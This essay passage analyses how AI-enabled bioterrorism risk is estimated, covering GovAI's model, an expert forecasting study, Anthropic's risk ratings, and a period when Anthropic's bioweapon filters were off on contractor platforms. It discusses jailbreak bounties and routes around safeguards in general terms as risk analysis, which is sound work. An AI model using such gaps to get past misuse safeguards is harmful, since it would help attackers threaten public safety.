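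There are few past biological attacks to count, so GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines case studies, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events in a simple model of a lone attacker. In this model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack.

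GovAI translates the increase into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A sceptic who thinks a lone attacker would typically cause a much smaller epidemic can keep the probabilities, change that average and see how far the total falls.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimated risk more directly by surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

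| | GovAI's model | Forecasting study, median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths |
| AI capability assumed | More graduates able to make a virus and plan an attack | Any of several, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test |
| Yearly chance without it | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| Yearly chance with it | 1.0% | 1.5% |

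The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3% if the annual risk stays at 0.3%, and about 14% if it stays at 1.5%.

The study also considered two kinds of safeguard. AI companies could keep their models' weights private and make the models harder to trick, and companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert put the risk at 0.4%, close to the original figure. The models' capability is the same as in the 1.5% case, so the experts thought safeguards could remove nearly all the risk it added. DNA screening, however, is largely outside AI companies' control.

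The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since both rely on expert opinion. They also concern different events, and the forecasting study's wording doesn't require the epidemic to be deliberate.

### How Anthropic argues for a level of risk

Anthropic's Risk Reports take a similar approach to the company's own models, but without the numbers. The first, *Risk Report* (February 2026), covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally. For each danger, it describes the threat, the models' abilities and the safeguards, then gives an overall rating. The rating covers both the risk Anthropic adds and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

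For known biological and chemical weapons, the threat is an individual or small group with few resources. Anthropic expects such a project to take months and a novice to need dozens of answers. It therefore considers a trick that defeats the safeguards once much less worrying than one that works repeatedly, on many questions, without making the answers worse.

The evidence on capability was mixed. In the uplift trial of written plans, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the control group's 25%. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as its mark for stronger protections, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest model at the time, and reserved such trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger protections. It concluded that its better models might already have reached its threshold for known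 weapons.

The argument for low risk therefore depended on the safeguards. Filters screened conversations as they happened, and Anthropic paid outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new way of reliably defeating them. More than 100 hackers took part in an average month. The company knew of no reliable method that had become public since it introduced the filters in May 2025, although it took longer than it had hoped to fix the weaknesses that hackers reported privately. It also considered other routes, such as stealing a model or abusing a trusted customer's access, and judged them unlikely. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

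Anthropic gave new weapons a worse rating, "low" with substantial uncertainty, even though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help experts make them. It reasoned that a well-funded group would have to try to develop such a weapon, succeed, and then release it, on purpose or by accident. It considered each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely. But the harm could be far worse than with known weapons, and much less is known about every step.

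Anthropic's two ratings took account of safeguards, the size of the possible harm and the company's uncertainty, all of which a threshold alone would miss. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 may have crossed the threshold for known weapons but had not crossed the one for new weapons, yet rated the risk from known weapons lower.

### The gap in the filters

Anthropic published its next report on August 14, 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a serious gap in the argument made in February. From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological filters did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and took part in about 133 million exchanges.

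A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so nobody was reviewing flagged conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have been hired by one of them.

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people wrote on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. According to Constantin, 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. This is fairly reassuring about what happened but less so about the risk, since access can be unsafe even if nobody happens to misuse it.

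In August, Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low" because it had learned that its safeguards covered fewer people than it had thought. The models had not become any better at biology. February's public list of people exempt from the filters left out the contractors. It included a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others.

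The actual risk and the rating changed on different dates. The risk rose when contractors got unfiltered access to the stronger models, and it fell in April 2026 when Anthropic closed the gap. A capability test of the same model would have given the same result the day before the gap was closed and the day after.

METR (2026) reviewed the section of February's report on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, and had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument. That section covers a different danger from weapons but uses the same kind of argument. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

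The capability evidence is getting weaker too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that it was less confident about an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. As that evidence weakens, the ratings depend more on safeguards, which makes mistakes like the one with the contractors more serious.

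### Predictions about a first attack

Researchers can also start from a disaster and work backwards. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues published on October 15, 2026, imagines that terrorists have used AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments might have contributed. The researchers illustrate their argument with two scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

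The focus on mistakes fits the contractor case well, since the weak points there were a wrongly used setting and poor vetting. It also restores a useful feature of the 2018 taxonomies, which considered many institutions that could prevent an attack, while thresholds mainly concern the developer.

Falsifiable predictions are better than scenarios that nobody could prove wrong. But predictions about how an attack will happen can't be checked until one does, and by then it is too late to prevent that attack. Even if all nine predictions came true, one attack would be a small test of how well the researchers understood the danger, because several of the predictions might have depended on the same correct guess. People can still use the scenarios now, by looking for the same mistakes in their own organisations.

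### Weaknesses and the modellers' replies

All these methods require an estimate of how many people will attempt an attack, and there is very little evidence on this for the worst attacks. Anthropic notes that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons and have caused limited casualties when they did. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the ways terrorists are expected to use AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable tools to sophisticated ones.

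That may be changing. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, December 2026) reported that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had integrated AI into its fighting and daily operations. Juelich also worked on the Belfer Center's predictions. The report is good evidence that a terrorist group wants to use AI, but we can infer little from AI's use in ordinary fighting about how often anyone will attempt a biological attack.

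A decade without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would hardly help distinguish between GovAI's two figures for the yearly chance of one, which are 0.15%, or 1.0% if AI has raised it. Such a decade has a probability of over 98% at the lower figure and about 90% at the higher. Ransomware attacks, by contrast, happen constantly, so SaferAI could check some of its estimates for common attacks against new data within a year or two.

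The modellers reply that other industries have managed with expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI paper, points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. SaferAI hopes that uplift trials and other tests will gradually replace some of the judgement. The comparison is only partly fair, because nuclear engineers know how a plant works and don't have to estimate how many people want to sabotage it.

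Experts can also make the same mistake together. Most participants in the forecasting study did not expect AI to outperform humans on the virology test until after 2030, though testing showed it already had, according to a TIME story republished by Wish Pittsburgh. Their median estimate of 1.5% applied to a capability that already existed when the study came out. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial with novices, expecting far more people to succeed with AI than did. So experts may underestimate how fast AI improves at tests and overestimate how much that improvement helps people in a laboratory. The two errors could partly cancel out, but this is not guaranteed.

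An estimate of total harm is much less certain than it looks when its inputs share a mistake. Suppose each of the four main ratios in the ransomware example (attackers, attempts, success and damage) could plausibly be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some offset others, and harm with AI is between about 2 and 10 times the baseline. If one false belief shifts all four in the same direction, the range is from 0.9 to 23 times, so AI could even slightly reduce harm.

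Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by simulating each expert's estimates separately before pooling them. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor therefore produces a consistently high total, and that pessimism isn't averaged away factor by factor. The method can't correct a belief that all nine experts share, and adding language models as experts may not help much if they learned from the same sources as the humans.

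A precise figure can also hide weak evidence. The SaferAI models use hacking puzzles to estimate how much AI helps with phishing, because Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for how well AI manipulates people. They acknowledge this limitation and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. Their main defence of publishing numbers is that it shows experts exactly where they disagree. This is persuasive, because two people who both call a risk "serious" may have estimates that differ by a factor of 100 without noticing. Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, makes a more modest claim for its study, that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase" the risk of an epidemic.

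Describing risk in words avoids false precision, but the descriptions can be too vague to test. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. If GovAI's figures were right and safeguards removed 95% of the increase in epidemic risk that AI would otherwise cause, the added chance of an epidemic would be about 1 in 2,400 a year. Many people would call that risk very low, but they might not if it were described as about 600 expected deaths a year.

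*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) offers a middle course. It assesses how conflicts outside the great powers would affect catastrophic terrorism, and rates the changes in attempts, success and severity separately, using phrases such as "realistic possibility" and "likely or probable". It also gives a confidence level for each judgement. British intelligence analysts use such phrases for set ranges of probability, with "likely or probable" meaning roughly 55% to 75%. Anthropic could define its ratings similarly. Even very wide ranges would let readers tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" meant twice the risk or 20 times the risk.

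The hardest problem is accounting for routes to harm that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts can't assign a probability to a catastrophe that isn't on their list. They also warn against inferring future dangers only from past ones. SaferAI's preference for common types of attack has this weakness, although it makes the baselines more reliable.

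The public part of Anthropic's February report, for example, considers seven ways an attacker might get sustained help from a protected model. None of them matches what went wrong with the company's contractors. The closest is abuse of a trusted customer's exemption, which the company judged unlikely. Estimating the probability of any of the seven more exactly would not have revealed that the list was incomplete.

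Other omissions are deliberate. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's main threat models still exclude hacking, and worries that a list of chosen threats comes to seem like a complete list of those that matter. Breaking Defense (2026) published an argument that AI companies should give about as much weight to conventional terrorist attacks as to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire terrorism experts. A risk model can include conventional attacks more easily than a threshold can, because it can add up the damage from many smaller attacks.

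Carpenter and colleagues propose a process they call "dark speculation", in which one group keeps inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios and another estimates their likelihood and cost, as an insurer would. They don't claim that it predicts the future. It would probably find some routes to harm that a risk model had missed, especially if the people inventing scenarios had access to a company's internal systems. An outsider could imagine a dishonest contractor but couldn't check the settings and discover that the filters were off.
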